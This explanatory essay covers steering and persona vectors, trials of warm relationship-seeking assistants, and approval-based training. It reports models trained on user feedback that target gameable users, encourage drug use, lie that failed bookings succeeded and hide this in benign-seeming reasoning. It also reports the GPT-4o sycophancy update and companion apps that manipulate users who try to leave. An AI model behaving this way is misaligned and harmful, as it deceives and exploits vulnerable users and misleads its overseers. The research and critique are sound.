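For example, in a layer with only three numbers instead of several thousand, if the extraverted replies averaged (2.0, 0.5, –1.0) and the introverted ones averaged (0.8, 0.7, –0.4), *v* would be (1.2, –0.2, –0.6). With λ = 0.5, the software would change activations of (1.0, 0.6, 0.2) to (1.6, 0.5, –0.1). The later layers would compute from these altered numbers, and the reply would be more extraverted even though the prompt doesn't mention extraversion.

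In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) followed this procedure for altruism, which isn't one of the Big Five. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 50 moral dilemmas, then had a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, answer each one under five altruistic instructions and five selfish ones. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50. Their vector was the average difference between Qwen's activations for the altruistic and selfish answers at layer 20 of 28.

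They then gave the model $100 to share with a stranger. It gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 at λ = 3. Steering also made the word "kind" common in its explanations, while "utility" almost disappeared. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less predictable effects.

Steering can also change an assistant's tone more than its behavior, or move the two in opposite directions. In a game about making amends for a past loss, strong steering tripled the model's altruism ratings but raised its payments by only half. In some games, a separate forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving to the rater but make less forgiving choices. A deployer that checked only a steered assistant's tone could misjudge how it would treat customers.

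Anthropic's version of the technique, published by Chen and colleagues in 2025, made the name "persona vectors" popular. It starts from a plain-language description of a trait, and Chen and colleagues used it on sycophancy, hallucination (making things up) and "evil". Developers can use a vector to monitor a trait as well as control it, by measuring how strongly the trait is present in the model's activations. These three traits are faults that a developer would want to detect and remove, but reversing the sign of λ adds sycophancy instead of reducing it.

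### Where steering falls short

The Big Five directions that Frising and Balcells found in Llama 3.3 70B were much better at detecting a trait than at controlling it. The researchers had the model answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and then answer other questions in character. Using regression instead of a difference of averages, they found a direction for each trait that best predicted the characters' scores. The directions separated adjectives typical of a trait from adjectives typical of its opposite, even though the researchers had not used those adjectives to find them. (This detects the personality in the text that a model is processing, which is not yet a test of whether it can detect a user's.)

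When the researchers added the extraversion direction, the model switched between choosing extraverted and introverted statements about itself. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering made no difference at any strength. Steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer. Beyond a strength of 0.4, the model produced gibberish.

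*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports more success with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A model acting as judge scored the steered answers 90.8 out of 100 for showing the intended personality trait, slightly above the 87.9 for answers produced by prompting. The two papers may disagree partly because their methods differed. Frising and Balcells changed the activations only at the last piece of the user's input and assessed open-ended answers by reading them. Bas and Novak used a difference of averages and an automatic judge, which may have been more lenient.

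Their steered answers were less coherent and less relevant, however. Over all 50 behaviours they tried, from personality traits to talking like a pirate, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. As they steered more strongly, the trait became more noticeable up to a point and then faded, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout.

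Steering may also change what an assistant talks about. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026), a reply with openness increased describes the thrill of a new hobby, while one with openness decreased describes juggling projects at work. Such invented personal details might be charming in a companion chatbot, but an insurer would have to stop its assistant from making them up.

Traits can also interfere with each other. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested every pair of 19 general traits, including the Big Five, by adding both traits' vectors to Qwen3-8B at full strength. The model expressed both traits in 64 of the 171 pairs. In 67 pairs one trait dominated, and in the other 40 both were much weaker than when steered alone.

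Researchers disagree about why combinations fail. Frising and Balcells found directions for the five traits that were nearly at right angles, which suggests that one could adjust each trait separately. According to Zai and colleagues, Bhandari and colleagues found that Big Five directions depend on each other, and that even directions at right angles need not have separate effects on behaviour. Zai and colleagues, who used Jung's theory of psychological types, extracted a direction for two tendencies together and found that the sum of the two individual directions reproduced only part of it.

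Settings also don't carry over well from one model to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tendency that Zai and colleagues could change most was concern for other people's feelings, which ranged over 53 points on a 100-point questionnaire scale. The same tendency ranged over only 20 points in Qwen3-8B and 24 in Gemma 3 4B. Most of the movement in Llama was downwards, because the unsteered model already scored 82. The steering strengths that gave the widest usable range never exceeded 5% of the length of the activations in Gemma, but reached 50% in Llama.

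Zeng and colleagues found a similar contrast. They could strengthen 16 of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, but seven in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, another seven were already strong without steering and four resisted it. They also used the gpt-oss model to judge the answers, including its own, which makes the comparison less certain.

In both models, the traits that responded best to steering tended to be exaggerated or undesirable. Excessive validation and sycophancy were among the five most steerable traits in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues also tested 17 traits of a therapist's manner, ten of which a psychologist marked as undesirable. The models did not show any of these ten strongly by default, but steering could bring out all of them, including premature reassurance and inappropriate intimacy. Steering could add little to empathy and trustworthiness, which were already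 strong, so a deployer would have less room to make an assistant kinder than to make it more flattering.

### Access, cost and switching

For most companies, the choice between these methods depends first on their access to the model. An insurer that rents a model over the internet can write a system prompt and perhaps pay for fine-tuning, but it normally can't alter the activations. To use steering, it would have to run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) or get the developer to offer steering as a service.

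| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to write instructions | The weights, or a developer's training service | The activations while the model runs |
| Work in advance | Write and test a description | Collect examples and train | Build and test a vector for each trait |
| Change of persona between users | Swap some text | Load another version | Change λ |
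| Main weakness | Role and context can override it | Slow and costly to revise | Prompts can override it, and high strengths damage replies |

After the subtraction, finding good settings for a vector still takes hours of computation. Zeng and colleagues tested each trait at five layers and six strengths, which took 9.6 hours per trait for Qwen3-8B on a single H100, a data-centre processor. With gpt-oss-20b, it took between 3 and 12.6 hours, depending on the hardware and the maximum answer length. At 9.6 hours each, the Big Five traits would take 48 hours on one processor. A deployer has to do this only once per model and can then use the vectors for any number of customers.

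Zeng and colleagues also propose a preliminary check that scores the model's ordinary answers to see whether a trait is already strong. The check requires about a thirtieth as many steered answers per trait as the full search, and it agreed with the full search on roughly nine in ten traits.

A prompt needs no such search, but the model has to process the description in every conversation, which adds a small amount of computation that grows with the description's length. A prompt is probably still the obvious choice for a company that wants to change persona with every customer, since it works with the best commercial models and anyone can read and edit it. Steering can be adjusted continuously, which makes it useful to researchers who want to vary one trait in measured steps, as in the four-week trial of a relationship-seeking assistant.

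### A persona for every turn

Rahman and Desai presented the design mentioned earlier, which they call a Fluid Personality Framework, at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026. Before every turn, software resets the assistant's role and the strength of its personality to suit the task, the user's traits and their past conversations. A fitness assistant might switch between the roles of "Planner", "Cheerleader" and "Tutor", using linking phrases to smooth the changes. Roles can also be non-human, such as a "Library" for looking things up.

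The strength of the role's traits could be low, medium or high. For an urgent medical reminder, the assistant would cut the friendly chat and sound more conscientious. For a user trying to change a habit over several months, it might add encouragement. Rahman and Desai suggest that prompts could change the role.

Rahman and Desai base the idea partly on an experiment with a voice assistant that changed its role to fit the situation, acting as a "Genie" for commands, a "Star Trek Computer" for information and an "Admirer" for small talk. People enjoyed it more than an assistant with a single persona and were more willing to adopt it, but they trusted it about the same. This supports adapting to the task, which an assistant can usually tell from the user's request, but not to the user's personality. Rahman and Desai have not yet tested the complete design.

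Setting the assistant's personality would depend on the weakest estimates. If the software estimated introversion from ordinary requests for help, with a correlation around .1 or .2, it would say less to many people who would have liked more conversation. Rahman and Desai's earlier finding that most people preferred a moderate personality suggests a sensible default for uncertain cases. The assistant could also ask users to answer the 20 statements of the Mini-IPIP, which take a few minutes and would give a better estimate than months of questions about flights. A user who only wants shorter replies can say so without having her personality assessed.

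## A four-week trial of a steered, relationship-seeking assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered a single trait, relationship-seeking, and measured its effect on about 2,000 British adults over four weeks. Most studies of steering, by contrast, test a model without any users, and most studies of users last for one conversation. A strongly relationship-seeking model makes jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in the user and expresses interest in growing closer to them.

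### Five strengths of one trait

Kirk and colleagues applied their steering vector to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths: –1, –0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The assistant was cold and formal at –1, unsteered at 0, and at its warmest and most sociable at +1. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at +0.27, so ordinary chatbots were already on the warm side of the scale.

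A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that the assistant seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the vector's strength increased, with no clear trend in its coherence. Sycophancy on an automated test also rose, from 37% at a strength of –1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Some of the warm assistants' appeal may therefore have come from agreeing with people.

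In the main trial, 2,026 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person a steering strength, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters, or British policy debates) and an assistant with or without access to their earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly divide people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons within the main trial.

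The main results compare the two warm steering strengths with the two reserved ones and leave out the unsteered model. All outcomes below use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus reserved, in points |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 |
| Engaging | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (could be chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the assistant | +2.71 |
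| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the assistant as a friend, not a tool | +14.48 |

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a game he enjoys less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the assistant was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about how sad people felt when conversations ended.

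After the first conversation, people rated the warm assistants 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm assistants and rose by 0.19 for the reserved ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the reserved assistants more engaging over time. A company that compared the two after only one session would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth nearly threefold. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage.

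Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all strengths, and faster with warmer assistants. People's sense of being connected and understood fell by 1.70 points a week, also faster with warmer assistants. This makes it less likely that they were sadder to leave because the relationship was getting better, as happens in friendships.

Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid daily task, but that would apply equally at every steering strength, so it can't explain why sadness rose faster with the warmer assistants.

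The averages could hide people whose liking and wanting moved together, so the researchers also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over time. Both rose for 44.8% of participants and fell for 19.1%. Another 12.7% liked the assistant more but wanted it less, while 23.4% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this sign for every 20 given a warm assistant instead of a reserved one. The estimate rises to one more for every 12 when they compare emotional conversations with a warm assistant to political conversations with a reserved one.

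"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, because the classification used only the direction of each trend. A person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point while her sadness rose slightly would count. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but no adequate evidence of true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues instead that people's use of AI companions shows all four established markers of attachment, including a lasting desire to stay close.

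### Saying goodbye

People may not report their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues also tested their behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could say goodbye to their assistant or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay.

After the month, about 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had only one conversation. The 28% is a useful baseline for ordinary politeness, since people have long been known to be polite to computers. Those who said goodbye after the month also reported much more sadness when conversations ended, 65.6 points against 35.9.

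However, the warm assistants did not get significantly more goodbyes than the reserved ones overall. The rate was highest for moderately warm assistants but also rose at the coldest setting. The researchers suggest that people said goodbye to the coldest assistant because they were curious how such a formal system would respond. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. The goodbye test is therefore better evidence that some attachment comes from a month of use than that it comes from warmth.

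### Why a moderate strength had the largest effect

Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a steering strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The table averages those two strengths, so it understates the effects at +0.5.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes unsettling when it looks almost human. A little humour and interest in the user is pleasant, but an assistant that professes deep feelings or describes a childhood makes claims that people know are false of a machine. The calibration study makes it less likely that the strongest setting simply produced worse writing. The researchers did not test the uncanny valley explanation directly, for instance by removing the claims of lived experience while keeping the warmth. Because they tested only five strengths, the peak could be anywhere from a little above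 0 to somewhat below +1.

The moderate assistant also did best in *Vibe Check*, which used a different model and a prompt instead of steering. A company that wants users to become attached apparently doesn't need an extreme persona. The typical model of 2025 was already about halfway between no steering and the most effective strength tested.

### Better moods but no better health

Warm assistants left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation, by 2.89 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The upper limits of the confidence intervals were very small benefits of 0.06 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.13 in social health.

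The topic of conversation had a clearer effect than the assistant's persona. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had just one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the emotional conversations more as a missed opportunity than as a direct harm.

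Everyone in the main trial used an assistant, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined that question more closely in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by having 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness a little and led people to spend more time with others, partly because they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, so an assistant may not need a warm persona to displace human company.

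### Access to earlier chats

The trial set the warmth of each participant's assistant at random instead of fitting it to their personality. The results therefore show how relationship-seeking affects people in general, not what happens when an assistant's warmth suits its user.

The closest the trial came to adapting the assistant to each user was giving it access to earlier chats. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues had suggested in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that people would perceive deeper relationships with AI as it became more personalised. In the trial, access to chat history made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the assistant, or to their health. But 83.6% of people whose assistant had access thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the rest. Those with the chat-history assistant also rated it slightly higher as a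 friend, by about 3 points.

Participants rated warm assistants about 9 points more personalised than reserved ones, even when the assistants had no access to earlier chats. A deployer could perhaps use warmth to give customers much of the feeling of being known, without having any information about them.

### Five days of personalised advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a separate Google DeepMind study from the one on harmful manipulation, focused mainly on personalisation. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the system prompt included a summary of their previous conversations. For a second, it included a description, based on a long survey, of their Big Five traits, work, values, hobbies and recent life events. A third group's chatbot had no personal information. The personalised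 chatbots had instructions to use this information in their content, tone and suggestions, usually without mentioning it.

Most of the changes happened in all three groups. With each day, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more willing to act on its advice. Personalisation did not make people feel closer. On a seven-point scale, average closeness was 4.22 with the survey, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. The topic changed each day, from the ingredients of a good relationship to planning a difficult conversation, so repeated use may not explain the whole trend.

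The differences between the groups mostly concerned advice and disclosure. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than the control group, by 0.34 to 0.39 points out of 7, though this gap later narrowed for the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use in the first session. It differed from the control group's chatbot only in its instructions, so the wording of those instructions is a more likely cause, at least for that group.

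The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the memory chatbot, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. After the study, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those in the control group.

These results are consistent with the four-week trial, which found no effect of chat history. They are also among the few results on an assistant that had access to people's Big Five traits for more than one conversation. However, the traits were a small part of a long description, and Akbulut and colleagues did not vary them separately. People also supplied the information themselves, so the study did not test profiles inferred by software.

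### Choosing the strength user by user

A deployer that steers its model could set a different strength for each user. Neither study tested this, so what follows is inference.

As with tailored messages, this can only help if people differ in what works best on them. Kirk and colleagues found large differences between people. Heavy users of AI, for instance, scored 11.4 points higher on sadness when conversations ended than people who rarely or never used it, but they showed this tendency with assistants in general. The researchers ran 104 tests of whether particular groups responded differently to the combination of warmth and emotional conversation, and none was significant after correction. Such tests can easily miss modest differences, and the reported characteristics were mostly demographics, health, AI use and attitudes, not Big Five traits.

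Suppose that people do differ, that each user has an ideal strength, and that an assistant's appeal falls with the square of its distance from that ideal. Let *s*² be the variance of the ideals. If everyone gets the average ideal, the average loss is proportional to *s*². If the deployer's estimates correlate with the true ideals at *r*, and it makes the best use of them, the loss falls to

(1 – *r*²)*s*²

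so the deployer recovers a share *r*² of what perfect knowledge would gain. At *r* = 0.4, that is 16%.

The software would make the best use of an estimate by moving only part of the way from the average towards it. If it matched the assistant to each estimate exactly, and the estimates varied as much as the true ideals, the loss would be 2(1 – *r*)*s*². This exceeds *s*² when *r* is below 0.5, so users would on average be worse served than if everyone got the same moderate assistant. Guided interviews estimate some traits with correlations below 0.5, and a personality trait would be an imperfect guide to how much warmth someone prefers.

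Instead of guessing, a deployer could try several steering strengths on each user and keep the one that worked. The choice would then depend heavily on how the deployer defined success. The strength that is most engaging in the first session may not be the one a user likes after a month, and a strength that keeps her coming back may not benefit her.

Steering would also make the choice harder for her to undo. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked an assistant to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. When the persona was set by a prompt, these requests lowered relationship-seeking by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. When it was set by strong steering, at a strength of 1.5 in either direction, they changed it by less than a quarter of a point. That stability is useful in an experiment, but in a product it could prevent users from getting less warmth when they ask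 for it.

### From attachment to influence

The published results of the four-week trial don't show whether attached users are easier to persuade. Participants had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus, but Kirk and colleagues have kept those results for a separate paper. The closest published measure is reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the assistant and acting on what it said. Warmth raised reliance by 2.71 points, and talking about emotional matters instead of policy raised it by 8.61.

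In the flood barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth alone made an assistant less persuasive. This experiment can't settle the question either, because participants had only one short chat and no time to become attached to the assistant.

Attachment could give a deployer influence in other ways. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described AI companions that expressed needs and made users feel responsible for meeting them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand what it meant to her. Someone who feels responsible for a companion may find it hard to refuse its requests or leave it, even if its arguments don't convince her.

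The company also controls whether the persona continues to exist. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. A company could exploit this by charging more to keep a familiar persona, without changing anyone's mind. The travel insurer has little of this power over a customer who opens the chat twice a year, but the company behind an assistant she talks to every evening could gain much more.

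## Assistants that learn a manner from users' approval

A company can unintentionally train an assistant to manipulate some users. Developers often refine a model with reinforcement learning, in which each reply the model writes receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. If the reward comes from users' approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, the model may learn whatever wins approval from each kind of user. Suppose the travel insurer trained its assistant only on customers' ratings, and anxious customers gave high ratings to replies that confirmed their fears, while calm customers gave them to plain answers. The assistant could then learn to alarm anxious customers while giving calm ones plain answers.

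### A model that singled out 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this possibility with language models playing the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. They repeatedly had the model answer the simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and then trained it towards the replies the users had approved.

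In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. In the other settings, they tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions. At first, all the users were "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could win their approval. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking assistant was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

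Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of gameable users in the therapy setting to as little as 2%. The model could read a short description of each user, which made gameable users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

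A little arithmetic shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose a harmful reply gains *g* in approval from a gameable user and loses *l* from anyone else. Giving harmful replies to everybody changes average approval by

0.02*g* – 0.98*l*

which is a gain only if *g* is more than 49 times *l*. But a model that can tell the two groups apart gains 0.02*g* and loses nothing. If it can only guess, and *g* equals *l*, targeting pays when the model is more than 49 times as likely to single out a gameable user as anyone else. Estimates of personality from ordinary chats are nowhere near that accurate. The descriptions in the simulation made the task much easier, although Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

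### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant went from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users are less likely to notice this manipulation than a missing reservation.

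Standard tests were also poor at detecting the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved harmful models' scores on these tests without making the models much safer. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

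### Later experiments, and what simulations leave open

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as a few real people would reward harmful replies, which seems likely. However, a model must also be able to recognise those people, and it is not given a description of real users' weaknesses.

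In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) made gameable users harder to recognise. They adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. In the advice and political settings, the models had to infer from users' writing which of them were gameable. Someone asking for advice might sound eager for validation, for example. One model told a simulated 23-year-old who wanted to smoke to stay thin for a modelling career that they would be "a fool not to try".

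Larger models were safer in the therapy setting but more harmful in the other two. The rank correlation between a model's size and how much worse it treated gameable users was –0.84 for therapy, +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics. When the researchers told the advice models that they were therapists, the link between size and harm disappeared. When they also described the users' vulnerabilities openly and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern came close to that in the therapy setting. Larger models seem more cautious when a warning sign is obvious, but also better at exploiting a subtle one.

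Safety training offered some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. But a model's behaviour before training on users' approval poorly predicted its behaviour afterwards. One 4-billion-parameter model treated both groups alike for the first half of this training, then became more exploitative than two smaller models.

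This is a partial replication. Half the users in these experiments were gameable, so Eshuijs and colleagues did not retest the 2% result. Language models again supplied the approval. Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, comparing five replies to the same message, which makes it harder for a model to learn behavior it rarely produces. Williams and colleagues had trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations from a pool of 160, so a rare harmful reply could influence the model if it scored very well.

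### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested approval training on real users. People using the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained a second model with a reward that combined those predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety.

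In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Hearts are rare, and this increase was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a third of the weight on hearts, the chatbot received 9.7% more of them and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

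The model also learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who wasn't leaving.

These results confirm that approval from real users can change a model's manner in ways its developer did not intend. They don't show that the model manipulated anyone or targeted a vulnerable group, because Han and colleagues did not compare how it treated different kinds of people within the same type of conversation.

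### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, affected far more people. OpenAI released it over April 24 and 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

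The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

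Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable test results and user feedback. In effect, it had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result.

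Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study that helps explain why the check failed. When people ask for advice, chatbots are on average 49% more likely than humans to affirm their existing view. Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when they gave bad advice. Talking to one about a personal conflict also made people more convinced they were right and less likely to apologise.

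OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a release.

Approval training went wrong in this update, but apparently without targeting particular users. Users complained about flattery in general, and OpenAI's accounts don't mention a vulnerable minority being treated differently. Widespread flattery may also be easier to correct than manipulation of a few users. OpenAI saw the problem within two days because so many people did, whereas a model that misled one user in fifty might draw few complaints.

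### Warm models make more mistakes

A model can become less truthful even if nobody rewards it for agreeing with people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, changing the content as little as possible. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

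| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, allowing for differences between models and tests | 7.4 |
| When the user also expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| When the user also stated a wrong belief | 11 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the extra errors were a relative increase of about 60% on average. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract are larger than the average increase on any of the four tests in their plain form.

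Two checks suggest that warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so the training had not simply damaged them. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

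Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. In the preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such prompts raised errors by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. The steered assistants in the four-week trial also became more sycophantic as they became warmer.

This complicates the distinction between style matching and argument tailoring. An insurer might make its assistant warmer only for anxious customers, intending to change only the tone. These results suggest the assistant could also become more likely to give those customers wrong answers, even though no one at the insurer decided to mislead them. For example, it might agree that their existing policy won't cover a missed connection when it does.

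### Keeping users from leaving

Meta's use of heart reactions from users as a training signal rewarded a chatbot for saying goodbye. Companies that sell companion chatbots have a reason to reward keeping users in the conversation instead, because they earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising when people stay longer.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. In some replies, the companion told the user it was too soon to leave. In others, it hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm.

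The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time.

In a separate experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, then sent it a farewell and received one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one, but by less.

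People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and there was no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had "grabbed" them. In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that measured only session length could be harming its own business.

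The study is good evidence that these replies are common and that they keep users from leaving for a minute or two, but weaker evidence about why the apps produce them. A company might have written the tactic into a prompt or trained its model to lengthen sessions, but the model could also have learned clingy dialogue from fiction, and on some of the apps users create the characters themselves. The incentive to keep users doesn't explain the differences between apps very well, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and Chai had by far the lowest rate of the three. The simulated users had new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps were not adapting these replies to anyone's personality. A companion app that had a record of which kind of plea had worked on a user before might keep that user longer.

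### Chosen and inferred settings in ChatGPT

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. By late 2026, users could keep the default or pick one of six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, they can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and use of emojis. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, where users can tell ChatGPT about themselves and how they want it to respond.

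With all of these settings, the user chooses the manner and can see her choice, which makes them very different from an insurer's private estimate of her neuroticism. But a user who chooses a friendly assistant has not agreed to a less accurate one. OpenAI says that a personality changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. The experiments on warmth give some reason to check whether accuracy also stays the same.

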